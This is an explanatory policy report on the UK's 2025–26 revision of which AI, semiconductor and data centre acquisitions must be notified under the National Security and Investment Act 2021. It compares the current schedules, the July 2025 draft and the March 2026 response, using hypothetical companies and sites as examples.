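# The UK's 2025 consultation on which AI, chip and data centre acquisitions must be notified to government

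## How the UK screens acquisitions, and why it reopened the list

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (the NSI Act) lets the UK government examine takeovers and other purchases on national security grounds, and attach conditions to them, block them or unwind them. The main powers took effect on 4 January 2022 and apply across the economy. A buyer of a company that does certain listed work in the UK must also get approval before the deal completes. A separate set of regulations (the Regulations) lists this work in 17 areas of the economy, including artificial intelligence, computing hardware and data infrastructure.

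On 22 July 2025 the government published a redraft of much of that list and asked for comments. On 12 March 2026 it announced how it would change the redraft. Neither step changed the law, so there are now three versions of the AI and computing entries: the text in force since January 2022, the July 2025 draft, and the March 2026 response. The wording determines whether the buyer of a small machine-learning firm, for example, can complete on the day of signing or has to wait for clearance.

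### What counts as gaining control

The NSI Act applies when somebody gains control of a company or other entity, which can happen well below a majority stake. Under section 8, a buyer gains control when its shareholding or its share of voting rights rises from 25% or less to more than 25%, from 50% or less to more than 50%, or from below 75% to 75% or more. A buyer also gains control, whatever the percentage, by acquiring votes that let it pass or block any class of resolution governing the company's affairs. For example, an investor whose shareholding rises from 20% to 30% crosses a shareholding threshold. A later rise to 45% does not cross one, but a further rise to 55% does.

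An investor also has a looser form of control if a stake or right lets it "materially" influence the company's policy. An investor with 15% and a board seat might have this influence, depending on the facts. Material influence never triggers mandatory notification, but the government can still examine the deal.

The NSI Act also covers acquisitions of assets, meaning land, physical property, and ideas or information with economic value, such as source code and algorithms. Someone who acquires the right to use an AI company's code without buying a stake in the company doesn't have to notify the government, but the government can still intervene.

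None of these tests depends on the buyer's nationality. The NSI Act "applies equally to all acquirers regardless of origin", according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026), though people often describe the Act as foreign investment screening. Dan Spacie explains the reasoning for this equal treatment in *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary of 28 September 2026 for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. He writes that the government tries to prevent disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to British defence and intelligence capabilities or their supply chains, and the transfer of useful technology to an adversary. Only the last depends heavily on where the buyer comes from. A British owner can also shut a production line that the armed forces rely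 on. Buyers with UK links featured in about half of the deals that the government examined in depth in 2025–26.

### Notification, review and call-in

A buyer about to gain control, through shares or votes, of a company doing listed work must file a notice and wait for approval. Notification is voluntary for any other deal within the NSI Act, and the buyer, the seller or the target company can file.

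The government can call in a deal, meaning examine it in depth, even if nobody notified it or it has already completed. To do so, the minister must reasonably suspect that the deal has created, or may create, a risk to national security. The minister must call in a completed deal outside the mandatory regime within six months of learning of it and within five years of its completion. A cautious buyer may prefer to file voluntarily, because the government cannot call in a deal it has cleared unless its decision rested on false or misleading information.

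A filing goes to the Investment Security Unit, the Cabinet Office team that runs the system. Officials first decide whether to accept the form, checking that it is complete and contains enough information for a decision. The NSI Act requires them to do this "as soon as reasonably practicable" but sets no limit in days, and the main review period starts only once they accept the form. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Business as usual?* (2026), the median wait for acceptance of a mandatory filing rose from seven working days to 11 in the year to March 2026. In July 2026 the government removed its five-working-day target for acceptance from its guidance.

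After accepting a notification, the government has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in. It clears most deals at this stage. If it calls a deal in, it has another 30 working days, which the minister can extend by 45 if they reasonably believe the deal poses a risk and need more time to assess it. Any further extension requires the buyer's written agreement. The review period also pauses while the government waits for a reply to a formal demand for information or for a witness to attend. Without pauses or agreed extensions, the review of a notified deal can last up to 105 working days after acceptance, or about five months.

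During an in-depth review, the minister can make an interim order to stop the parties from pre-empting the result, for example by handing over sensitive code. The review ends with either a notice that the government will take no further action or a final order. To make a final order, the minister must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the risk exists, and must reasonably consider the order's terms necessary and proportionate. A final order can block the deal, but more often it allows the deal on conditions. A&O Shearman's examples include keeping a capability in the UK and following set rules on data handling.

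A notifiable acquisition is void, meaning it has no legal effect, if it is completed without approval or in breach of a final order. A buyer who completes without approval and without a reasonable excuse also commits a criminal offence, and the government can impose a civil penalty instead of prosecution. The five-year limit on call-in does not apply to such a deal.

If a deal is void because it was completed without the required approval, anyone materially affected can apply to have it validated retrospectively. Once officials accept the application, the government has 30 working days to validate the deal or call it in for review. If nobody applies, the government must still do one or the other within six months of learning about the deal. Completing the deal without approval remains an offence even if the deal is later validated.

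Enforcement has so far been mild. Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *It’s that time of the year again*, a note for the law firm Linklaters, report that the government identified 42 potential offences of completing acquisitions without approval in the year to March 2026. It imposed no penalties but asked the parties for reassurance that they had taken steps to prevent a repeat. For most buyers, the stronger incentive to file is probably the risk that an unapproved acquisition will be legally void.

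### How the Regulations work

Ministers made the list in November 2021 through secondary legislation under the NSI Act, *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), numbered SI 2021/1264. Each of its 17 schedules covers one area. The explanatory note lists artificial intelligence, computing hardware and data infrastructure, along with six other fields of technology (synthetic biology, quantum technologies, advanced robotics, advanced materials, cryptographic authentication, and satellites and space). It also lists four kinds of infrastructure (energy, transport, communications and civil nuclear) and four areas close to the state (military and dual-use items, defence, critical suppliers to government, and suppliers to the emergency services).

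Each schedule describes activities, and the test is whether a company carries on any of them. The AI schedule can therefore cover a company for which AI is a sideline, but calling itself an AI company is not enough to bring a company within it. Some schedules also set a minimum size, such as the turnover thresholds in the communications schedule, but there is no general exemption for small companies.

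Notification is mandatory only if the company also carries on the listed activity in the UK. The government's call-in power is broader and extends to foreign companies that only supply goods or services to people in the UK. If a developer based abroad sells software to British customers but does all its listed work outside the UK, the government can call in its acquisition, but the buyer does not have to notify.

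Definitions at the start of the Regulations apply across the schedules and can widen them considerably. "Development" means every stage before production, from design research to prototype testing, so a company can fall within a schedule that uses the term long before it has anything to sell. "Production" includes integration, inspection and quality assurance.

The buyer and its lawyers must therefore make the first judgement about whether they need permission, by comparing a description of the target's work with 17 schedules, some of them highly technical. If the wording is too broad or vague, cautious buyers will notify harmless deals, and if it is too narrow or out of date, a risky deal can complete without the government hearing of it. The government began revising the schedules in 2023 to reduce both errors.

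### From the 2023 call for evidence to the March 2026 response

In November 2023 the Conservative government published a call for evidence on how the NSI Act was working. The government received 110 full responses, 41% of them from law firms and 15% from banks or investors, and replied in April 2024. The Labour government that took office that July inherited the results. The Regulations also required it to publish a review within three years of their start, and it did so about two weeks before the deadline, on 19 December 2024, in the *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2024).

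The review assessed the Regulations against three objectives: to cover the acquisitions most likely to need scrutiny, to leave out those unlikely to need it, and to let businesses tell with confidence which acquisitions are covered. It concluded that the Regulations were "generally achieving their objectives", but that a small number of improvements were possible.

The evidence supports that verdict only in part. To look for gaps in the list, officials counted risky deals that had reached them by other routes, and found few. But the count would miss any risky deal that nobody notified and officials never noticed, as the review acknowledges. On clarity, 55% of respondents to the call for evidence said they understood which activities the list covered, and 25% said they did not. The UK government suggested that some of the 25% may have had other parts of the system in mind. Even so, 25% is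 a lot for such an experienced group, since more than three-quarters of respondents had been involved in deals that had gone through the process.

Some respondents wanted generative AI added to the list, while others thought the AI schedule was already too broad. The review cites AI in farming and in medical diagnostics as uses the government might remove. Government experts separately advised looking more closely at activities in AI and data infrastructure that the list did not yet cover. There was wide support for giving semiconductors their own schedule instead of leaving them inside advanced materials.

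On 22 July 2025 Pat McFadden, then the minister in charge of the system, opened a 12-week consultation on the redrafted schedules. He told Parliament that he expected a "minimal overall impact on notification volumes" (McFadden, 2025). In the same statement he announced a plan to remove the mandatory notification requirement for certain reorganisations within corporate groups and for the appointment of liquidators, special administrators and official receivers. That plan also needs legislation, but it was not part of the consultation.

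The consultation closed on 14 October 2025. It put six questions:

1. Do the changes achieve their stated policy objectives?
2. Are the draft schedules clear enough for businesses and investors to work out for themselves whether they must notify?
3. Are the technical and scientific terms correct, clear and commonly understood?
4. Are the estimates of how many businesses and notifications the changes would affect right?
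5. Do emerging technologies pose notable new risks that the draft misses?
6. Does the draft cover anything that does not warrant mandatory notification?

On 12 March 2026 the government published command paper CP 1529, its consultation response to the *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). It had received 41 responses. Of the 36 submitted through the online portal, 39% were from law firms, 28% from businesses in the listed sectors, 8% from higher education institutions and 8% from trade bodies. That is about 14 law firms and ten businesses across all the sectors under revision. The published breakdown has no separate figure for banks or investors, who have to notify the government, although some may be among the remaining sixth.

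Percentages are unreliable with so few responses. The UK government noted, for example, that 86% of respondents said they understood how the NSI Act works, up from 73% in the 2023 call for evidence. The two groups were different, and the later one was much smaller, so the rise is weak evidence that businesses in general understand the system better. The responses are more useful as expert criticism of the drafting. The AI schedule attracted the most criticism, with 25 responses.

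The government promised to narrow the AI schedule, kept the broad scope of its new semiconductor schedule, and declined to exempt smaller data centres. A footnote in its response defines "changes" as changes to the July 2025 proposals, not to the Regulations in force, so a narrowed schedule may still be wider than today's law in some respects. The response describes what the revised AI schedule should achieve but does not include the text.

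### The legal position in December 2026

The 2021 Regulations remain in force. In the foreword to the March 2026 response, the minister, Darren Jones, said he intended to lay secondary legislation before Parliament "later this year", but the timing given in the body of the document is only "in due course". On 14 July 2026 the Cabinet Office repeated its intention to legislate, including for the exemption for internal reorganisations. Mitchell and colleagues nonetheless described the reform that month as in hiatus, with a change of Prime Minister adding to the uncertainty. In late September, with Andy Burnham in office, RUSI still described the new sector definitions as "subject to secondary legislation".

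No amending regulations appear to have followed by early December. On 21 October the official legislation website showed no outstanding changes to the 2021 Regulations. An updated impact assessment is due to accompany the new regulations, and the government has promised fuller guidance on the schedules. Both Houses of Parliament had to approve the 2021 Regulations in draft, and new regulations made under the same power need the same approval. Even if ministers lay a draft before the end of the year, buyers will have to use the 2021 text until the replacement comes into force.

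## Artificial intelligence: from listed purposes to building or modifying systems

Schedule 3 of the Regulations deals with AI. Under the current text, a buyer must notify only if the target company works on AI for one of three listed purposes. The government wants the test to depend instead on whether the company creates or modifies AI systems. The change would probably make no difference for a maker of face-recognition software. But the new test could cover developers of general-purpose models, and firms that adapt those models for business customers, whatever the models are for.

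### The test in force since 2022

Schedule 3 of *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* defines AI as technology that enables the programming or training of a device or software to perceive environments through data, interpret data using automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. The device or software must do all three in pursuit of "a specific objective". Cognitive abilities include reasoning, perception, communication, learning and planning.

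Most machine-learning software probably meets this definition, but that alone does not make a deal notifiable. The company must also carry on one of two activities:

- research into AI
- developing or producing goods, software or technology that use AI

It must do so for at least one of three purposes:

- identifying or tracking objects, people or events
- advanced robotics
- cyber security

The listed purposes narrow the definition most, and "events" is the loosest term in them. Objects and people suggest cameras and surveillance, but an event can be almost anything, such as a fraudulent payment, an engine fault or the start of an infection. The British Private Equity and Venture Capital Association, or BVCA (2025), whose members invest in many such companies, told the government that some members had to notify deals involving AI that detects sepsis or analyses images of the heart or bone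 marrow. It said officials had rejected notifications for AI used to monitor and manage dementia and Parkinson's disease as out of scope. The BVCA does not name the products, and differences between them may explain the outcomes. Still, it is hard to see how a buyer could tell from the word "events" which of these deals had to be notified.

The word "use" also makes the schedule's scope unclear. A company that merely runs AI software is not researching, developing or producing anything, so on a plain reading it falls outside the schedule. But a company that builds a product around somebody else's model is developing software that uses AI. The general definitions of "development" and "production" blur the line further because both include integration work. Schedule 3 contains the verbs "developing" and "producing" rather than these defined nouns, but a cautious lawyer would give them the same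 meaning. On that reading, a business that connects a purchased AI tool to its own systems may be doing listed work.

In practice, companies consider more than their own aims when assessing whether the schedule covers their work, although its wording (work carried on "for" a listed purpose) suggests that those aims are decisive. Bristows' *National Security Regime*, a law firm's note on the consultation, describes companies as having to assess both what their AI does and what it could do, regardless of how they deploy the AI or how much it matters to the product.

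General-purpose models fit this structure badly because a developer falls within the schedule only through one of the three listed purposes, whatever the size or abilities of its model. During the 2023 call for evidence, the government took the view that generative AI was not directly in scope, according to Inside Global Tech's *UK Government Consults on Amending Mandatory Filing Obligations for AI Acquisitions* (2024). A developer would be covered if, for example, it trained its model to find security flaws in code or to control robots, and most large developers probably do something of this kind. Even so, the schedule would cover a five-person firm that counts lorries in video footage but not a company with a very capable model and no listed purpose.

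### The July 2025 draft

The UK government's *Consultation on the NSI Act Notifiable Acquisition Regulations* (2025) set out a new Schedule 3 with two main conditions. Condition A concerned developing AI systems or changing how they function, and Condition B concerned testing them.

In its later summary of the draft, the UK government described one removal and one addition. The draft removed cases where a company uses "off the shelf" AI as a tool within its internal processes. It added the development of AI systems where the work has any one of three results:

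- the technology is not available to consumers
- the work creates or improves AI capabilities
- the work increases the speed of computation

The removal was narrower than the phrase "off the shelf" suggests. The law firm Ashurst describes it as covering consumer AI, and Stephenson Harwood's *NSIA proposed amendments and consultation* (2025) adds that the licensee must do no further material research and development on the technology. An accountancy practice that uses a chatbot sold to the public would benefit, but it might not if it used a tool sold only to accountants, though the security risk is hardly greater. The BVCA raised this problem with tools for the accounting, financial and legal professions. It also pointed out that the consultation document stated a wider aim of leaving out any business that licenses AI from a third party without developing it further, and asked the government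 to write this into the schedule.

On its own, the government's summary suggests that the addition would cover nearly every British company that builds AI for other businesses. Most business software is not available to consumers, and almost any successful update to an AI product improves its capabilities. A routine fix that makes the product run faster might count as increasing the speed of computation. That part of the addition seems to be aimed at software and methods, since AI processors have their own entry in the list. The summary does not tie any of the three results to the old purposes.

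The government's forecast does not fit a reading that covers nearly every developer of business AI. Stephenson Harwood reports that the government expected the new schedule to take between one and 50 businesses out of scope, but such a broad test would surely have added many more than it removed. Either the draft is narrower than the summary's wording suggests, or the forecast was badly wrong. The BVCA doubted that anyone could be confident of the numbers, since businesses might interpret the new definitions differently and AI was spreading quickly.

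According to Stephenson Harwood, the testing provisions covered companies that test the safety of AI systems, evaluate the risk of disinformation or misinformation, or research AI capabilities that could endanger health or security. Even if these companies own no valuable models, they may see unreleased ones, learn where safeguards fail and develop methods for drawing out dangerous behaviour, all of which could help a hostile buyer. That is a plausible reason for screening their acquisition, although it applies much more strongly to a specialist laboratory than to a company checking a customer service chatbot for factual errors.

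### What respondents wanted and what the government accepted

The government says the 25 responses on the AI schedule broadly supported its direction, but some respondents thought it would still cover routine, low-risk work. The government does not say how many respondents made each suggestion, so a complaint could have come from two respondents or 20.

The government made its clearest concession to businesses that only use AI. Respondents had asked for an explicit exemption for companies that use licensed third-party AI without developing it further. The government promised to exclude the use of licensed third-party systems, and also the use of non-consumer AI for routine business activities. The accountancy practice should therefore no longer need to consider whether the public can buy its software. The government also said it would "refocus and split" Condition A so that it covers only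 companies that create or modify AI systems. It expects this to exclude companies involved only in end use "in most cases", but has not described the possible exceptions.

The government conceded less on modifications. Respondents wanted a materiality threshold in Condition A, because the draft could make any functional change to an AI system notifiable, however minor. The government will instead exclude "certain modifications" that companies make as part of routine deployment and IT policies. The exclusion depends on why a company makes a change rather than how much the change matters. A bank that adjusts a fraud model for its own use might qualify, but a software company that makes the same small adjustment in a product it sells might not.

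Much will depend on what counts as modifying an AI system. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, changes the model's parameters and would seem to count. A company can also change what a model does without changing its parameters, by writing standing instructions, giving it access to a database or connecting it to tools that let it act. These steps are ordinary use if "system" means the model, but they may count as modifying or even creating a system if it means the finished application. A large share of the software industry does such work. Neither the promised exclusions nor the new focus of Condition A makes clear which meaning applies.

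Respondents proposed limiting Condition B to sensitive activities, such as safety and security testing of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) or technical testing sold as a service. The government agreed to exclude testing that forms part of routine deployment. Beyond that, it said only that it would "reconsider" how to align the schedule with the types of testing that bear directly on national security. It has not adopted the frontier-model wording or said whether it should matter that testing is sold as a service.

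None of these promises withdraws the July 2025 additions. *What's caught and what's not?* (2026), by the law firm Macfarlanes, lists them alongside the new exclusions as changes the government still intends to make. A company that builds AI could therefore fall within a schedule that ministers describe as narrower.

### The case for a compute threshold

Some respondents also asked for thresholds based on computing power. The government recorded the request but did not answer it, and none of its announced changes includes such a threshold.

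The BVCA's version shows what one might look like. It wanted the UK to copy American rules under which, in its description, AI development counts only if the system meets at least one of these tests:

- its design is for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance
- its intended use is in cyber security, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots
- its training took more than 10²⁵ computational operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data were mainly biological sequences

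The last of these is a compute threshold, and the others are purposes that overlap with those already in Schedule 3. Under this proposal, the list would still cover a small company working on cyber security and would begin to cover the developer of a very large general-purpose model.

A numerical threshold is useful because a company can check whether it has crossed it. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the main threshold. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens needs about 5 × 10¹⁸, roughly one two-millionth of the threshold. A start-up that did only this fine-tuning would know at once that the compute test did not apply to it, whereas competent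 lawyers could easily disagree about whether it had "improved the capabilities" of AI.

However, training compute is a poor measure of several risks that the NSI Act is meant to address. Software that tracks people across a city's cameras can be sensitive even if it took far fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, and a company that tests other people's models may not train any itself. A compute threshold is also hard to apply to fine-tuning. If the law counts the operations used to train the original model, a start-up could exceed the threshold because of work it did not do. If the law ignores them, a company could make a powerful model more dangerous and stay far below the threshold.

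A fixed number would also become outdated as better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, and the Regulations have gone almost five years without an amendment. The American model is not a close match either, because its rules govern American investment in companies abroad. The BVCA attributes them to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which instead reviews foreign investment coming into the country. The rules are also changing, as the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposed rule open for comment until 7 December, would implement a new statute on outbound investment.

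A test based purely on activity, by contrast, would cover too many companies. "Creating an AI system" describes a company whose AI sorts recipes as well as one that builds a frontier model, so the test needs another limit to exclude harmless deals. A compute threshold would probably work best as an additional way to bring general-purpose developers into the schedule, with tests based on purpose or sensitive activity covering smaller systems. If the whole schedule required at least 10²⁵ operations, it would exempt too many companies that the government has good reason to examine.

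### Four companies under the three texts

The table compares four imaginary companies. Each does all its work in the UK, and a buyer is acquiring the whole company. The entries cover only Schedule 3. A company outside it might still fall within another schedule, and the government could call in any of the four deals. The July 2025 column is based on the government's summary and the law firms' accounts of the draft. "Wording awaited" marks results that depend on text the government has not published.

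| Company | Regulations in force | July 2025 draft | March 2026 response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer running licensed camera analytics to spot theft | Probably outside, because it only uses the software. Doubtful if it does its own integration work. | Probably outside if it develops nothing, but the exclusion for consumer AI may not help with a professional tool. | Outside if it only uses the software. Adjustments for its own shops are probably exempt too (wording awaited). |
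| Start-up fine-tuning an open-weight model for banks | Inside if the product detects fraud or cyber attacks. Probably outside if it only drafts letters. | Probably inside, because it improves a system that consumers cannot get. | Probably inside, because it modifies AI as its main business (wording awaited). |
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Inside only if some of its work serves a listed purpose. | Inside, because it creates or improves AI capabilities. | Inside on the stated policy, because it creates AI systems (wording awaited). |
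| Company that tests models for others | Inside if its research or testing serves a listed purpose, such as cyber security. | Inside if it tests for safety or researches dangerous capabilities. Less clear for ordinary performance tests. | Open, because the government is reconsidering which testing to cover (wording awaited). |

The start-up's position is the hardest to predict. Anybody can download an open-weight model's parameters, usually under a licence, so the start-up could argue that it uses "licensed third-party AI". But the government's exclusion is for use, and selling a retrained version goes beyond use. The argument would be stronger if the start-up didn't retrain the model and supplied only instructions and a connection to the bank's records.

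For the retailer, by contrast, the March 2026 response removes most of the doubt. Its cameras identify people and events, which the present schedule lists, so its lawyers currently have to rely entirely on the distinction between using software and developing it. An express exclusion would give them a stronger argument.

### Guidance or legal text

The government is also considering what to add to its guidance on the AI schedule's scope and definitions. In *National Security and Investment Regime (NSI) Reforms*, the law firm Irwin Mitchell welcomed the separation of AI users from developers but criticised the government for planning, in some areas, to update guidance without changing the legal wording. The objection is strong because guidance cannot alter the duty to notify. If a schedule's wording covers a company, an unapproved acquisition of it is void even if an example in the guidance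 suggested that the deal was harmless.

The complaint fits other parts of the list better than it fits AI. In defence, the government considers the schedule's breadth deliberate and, according to Macfarlanes, will use guidance on subcontractors to reduce unnecessary notifications. For AI, it has agreed to change the law as well as using guidance. The risk is that the new AI schedule will depend on words such as "modify" and "routine" and leave their meaning to guidance.

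In *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*, the UK government says it aims to answer feedback and "improve legal certainty for the investment community". Businesses had asked for this. Darren Jones told Parliament in his written statement on the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* that most respondents wanted clearer and more extensive guidance. The BVCA was among them, and asked for more examples of AI applications inside and outside the schedule. It said its members would prefer detailed guidance even at the risk that a court might later disagree with it, since no court had yet interpreted the relevant provisions.

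Officials can also revise guidance without waiting for Parliament, which is useful because AI changes quickly. Guidance is a good place for examples, such as whether a sepsis alarm identifies an "event" or whether connecting a model to a database modifies the model. But the exclusions belong in the schedule, where a buyer can rely on them.

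## Computing hardware and data centres: wider coverage

The government kept nearly all the wider coverage it had proposed for chips and data centres, but not for AI. Respondents asked for limits in both areas, and the government offered drafting changes and better guidance instead. The chip changes will probably affect buyers less than the data centre changes, because most British companies that design or make processors already fall within the Regulations. Many commercial data centres do not, and the new text would cover all third-party-operated data centres, whatever their size.

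### Processors and memory chips in the current text

Schedule 6 of the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities)* (2021) deals with computing hardware. Its central term is "computer processing unit", which includes central processors, graphics processors, specialist AI processors, microcontrollers, systems on chip and field programmable gate arrays (chips that a customer can reconfigure after manufacture). The schedule lists three kinds of work:

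- owning, creating, supplying or exploiting intellectual property relating to processing units, their designs or instruction sets, the low-level code that can control them, or memory chips
- designing, maintaining or delivering a service for the secure provisioning or management of that low-level code or of a processor's "roots of trust"
- fabricating or packaging processing units or memory chips

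Roots of trust are the components a system relies on for critical security functions, such as checking at start-up that nobody has altered the software. Anyone who can tamper with them may be able to compromise every device containing the chip.

The schedule sets no minimum performance, so it applies equally to the designer of a washing machine's microcontroller and the designer of an AI accelerator. It may also cover more software than its title suggests. The reference to low-level code seems to be aimed at firmware, but the Regulations do not define "low-level language", and AI engineers also write low-level code to make models run faster on graphics processors. A start-up that owns such code may have to consider the hardware schedule even if its AI work serves none of the purposes in Schedule 3.

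Schedule 1, on advanced materials, also covers chips. Its semiconductor entries include chip design, chip fabrication and some kinds of packaging. Its definition of chips includes systems on chip and field programmable gate arrays, which Schedule 6 also covers, so a company that designs systems on chip falls within both schedules.

The overlap is partial. Schedule 1's semiconductor entries do not mention memory chips or roots of trust, but they include thermal imaging, compound semiconductors for radio and microwave devices, and neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain. Schedule 1 also covers more activities, including research and the development of production equipment. Some of the drafting is odd. For example, part of the definition of "semiconductor" is "the accessibility of design and production for semiconductor devices and chips", which does not describe a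 semiconductor.

### The new Semiconductors schedule

The July 2025 draft moved the semiconductor entries out of Schedule 1 and merged them with Schedule 6. The UK government lists four additions: advanced packaging techniques, the wider design process for processing units and memory chips, semiconductor-related devices, and advanced chip designs.

Packaging turns a bare piece of silicon into a component that manufacturers can put in a circuit. The trade body techUK describes advanced packaging as combining several slices of a wafer in one package, which can improve the chip's performance. AI processors depend on it because placing memory right beside the processor lets data move between them faster. Schedule 6 already covers the packaging of processors and memory chips, so this addition probably matters most for companies that develop packaging techniques without packaging those chips themselves.

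The wider design process includes research and development, according to A&O Shearman's *UK National Security and Investment Act*. That could cover contractors who test or refine other companies' chip designs but own none. The law firm's summary does not specify how far removed from the finished design a contribution can be and still count.

According to McDermott's *UK Reforms National Security and Investment Regime* (2025), another law firm's note, the new schedule will cover materials that "can demonstrate semiconductor-like behaviour". Read literally, that is broad enough to include titanium dioxide, the pigment in most white paint, which physicists class as a semiconductor. Other words in the schedule may well exclude paint manufacturers, but the phrase helps to explain why several respondents complained that some of the language was unclear or could extend the schedule beyond the semiconductor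 industry.

### The dispute over "enablers"

The UK government received 23 responses on semiconductors. Respondents broadly supported a single schedule, which they expected to reduce duplication. Some wanted it to cover only devices that could threaten national security and to exclude mature technology. Some also said the wording on development and production and the term "enabler" were too broad.

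Schedule 1 currently defines an enabler as any material or process that is not itself on the list but is "used in the manufacture or application" of materials that are. In chipmaking, that could mean an etching gas, a polishing process or a cleaning chemical. Companies that develop or produce enablers are covered only if they designed the thing as an enabler, so a manufacturer of general-purpose solvent should fall outside the definition even if a chip factory buys some. The separate entry for providing "know-how or services of enablers" has no such limit, so a consultant who advises on a cleaning process that uses the same solvent could be covered.

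The government kept the scope of the July 2025 draft. It said the schedule was intentionally broad because semiconductors have both civil and military uses and many other critical technologies depend on them. It believed that narrowing the term "enabler" or the wording on development and production would leave significant gaps. It also rejected a more specific list of general-purpose power electronics containing compound semiconductors.

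This argument has some merit, because chip production depends on many specialised inputs, and a small company may be one of very few suppliers of a particular one. But in the same document the government agreed to narrow the definition of an enabler for critical minerals, so that low-risk activities would not require notification, even though it said those minerals have possible defence and dual-use purposes. Military usefulness therefore cannot fully explain why the government treated the two schedules differently. The government also did not say which chip suppliers a narrower definition would miss.

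The refusal to exclude mature technology is easier to defend. An older chip can be essential to a weapon or a power station. Feature size is the usual measure of how advanced a digital chip is, but it is a poor guide to the value of a gallium nitride amplifier in a radar. RUSI notes that many of the deals the government has examined in depth involve semiconductors, although this does not show how many involved mature products. The drawback is that buyers must notify the government of some acquisitions of companies that make ordinary components.

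The government promised to clarify the definition of packaging and to make clear that the schedule covers the provision of all designs, materials, parts or products that are "qualified or certified". Manufacturers commonly qualify a component by testing it against customer or industry requirements, so the second change could confirm that the schedule covers many routine suppliers.

### Data infrastructure in the current text

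Schedule 9 covers data infrastructure, but a commercial data centre can be very large and still fall outside it. The infrastructure must meet one of three descriptions:

- it stores, processes or transmits data used in running a listed public authority, and the company has a contract with the authority or knows from a notice that it is a subcontractor in the chain
- it lets providers of public communications networks or services exchange data, and no such provider owns it
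- it connects a public network to a network that includes a submarine cable

The list of authorities has more than 100 entries, including GCHQ, the Bank of England and the Queen Elizabeth II Centre, a conference venue in Westminster. NHS England is on the list, but individual hospital trusts and local councils are not.

The schedule covers companies that own, operate or manage infrastructure meeting one of the descriptions, and companies that manage the building it is in. It also covers installation and repair firms with physical access, companies whose services give them administrative access, and developers of software that controls such access.

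Size and commercial importance don't affect whether the schedule covers a company. It covers a company with a contract to store Met Office data in one rack, but not the operator of a very large site that serves only banks and retailers and where no public networks interconnect.

### From government contracts to data centres

The July 2025 draft added all data centres operated by third parties and certain cloud and managed service providers. It kept the entries for network interconnection and submarine cable links, according to A&O Shearman, but dropped the rule that a company's contract with a listed authority is enough on its own to require notification.

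According to *UK launches consultation on changes to mandatory notification requirements*, a law firm's article republished by Mondaq, the cloud addition covers providers that offer or resell infrastructure as a service (rented computing power, storage or networks) or platform as a service (a rented environment in which customers build and run their own software). Resellers may own no servers. McDermott predicted that many would consider this part of the draft too broad.

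Some of the public-sector work moved to Schedule 7, on critical suppliers to government. The schedule currently covers companies whose public contracts involve material classified SECRET or above, or require certain security accreditation or staff vetting. The draft added five "notifiable services" supplied below SECRET level to the 24 ministerial departments. According to Ashurst's *Proposed updates to the UK National Security and Investment Act Regulations*, a service would count if it "will or could" lead the company to generate or see material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. The government has since changed "could" to "is likely to", which is a worthwhile change because almost any IT supplier could come across a sensitive document.

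The government refused to narrow the five services, citing the growing risk of cyber attacks. Some respondents thought the move widened Schedule 7, but the government replied that Schedule 9 already covered the same businesses. Both can be right, because moving businesses from Schedule 9 to Schedule 7 expands Schedule 7 without increasing the total number covered. Some suppliers may no longer be covered, since 24 departments are far fewer than the authorities now in Schedule 9. How many depends partly on which other bodies the government names in the list it has promised to include.

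### Whether small data centres should be exempt

Most of the 16 responses on data infrastructure welcomed the focus on data centres. Several asked for a materiality threshold, so that buyers would not have to notify acquisitions of sites with little bearing on national security. The government rejected the idea because a threshold might exclude small data centres that are critical to somebody's operations, and because one buyer or group could accumulate many sites that were each below the limit.

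The government accepts a threshold for data centres in other legislation. The *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would regulate data centres as essential services, requiring operators to manage security risks and report serious incidents to Ofcom, the communications regulator. According to the UK Government's factsheet *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, the duties would apply to data centres with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt (MW), meaning the power supplied to the installed computing equipment in normal operation. The threshold is 10 MW for a data centre that serves only its owner.

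The Bill completed its Commons stages on 16 June 2026. MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026) reports that it went to the Lords the next day. It was still a Bill on 10 September, according to Gowling WLG's *Data and Cyber School*. The data centre duties will need secondary legislation to take effect, even after the Bill becomes law.

The table applies the planned Schedule 9 and the Bill to four hypothetical sites. None has a public-sector customer or connects public networks, so the current Schedule 9 covers none of them. Colocation means renting out space, power and cooling to customers who install their own servers.

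| Site | Planned Schedule 9 | Cyber security Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Colocation site, 0.3 MW | Inside | Outside |
| Colocation site, 5 MW | Inside | Inside |
| Bank's own data centre, 5 MW | Probably outside, because no third party operates it | Outside |
| AI developer's own data centre, 50 MW | Probably outside, unless the developer also sells cloud services | Inside |

The last row shows that the planned schedule is the looser of the two in some cases. It covers much smaller commercial sites but apparently leaves out very large private ones. The AI developer might still fall within Schedule 3, but a bank with its own 50 MW site probably would not.

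The government's first reason for refusing a threshold is fairly strong. A server with eight high-end AI processors can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a site just below 1 MW could hold nearly 100 such servers. It could instead hold almost 2,000 ordinary servers drawing 500 watts each, enough to run essential systems for many organisations. The factsheet cites two data centres serving one NHS trust that failed in the July 2022 heatwave, taking down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals. It does not give the sites' capacity, but the harm came from losing the systems they ran, and a power threshold does not measure how important those systems are.

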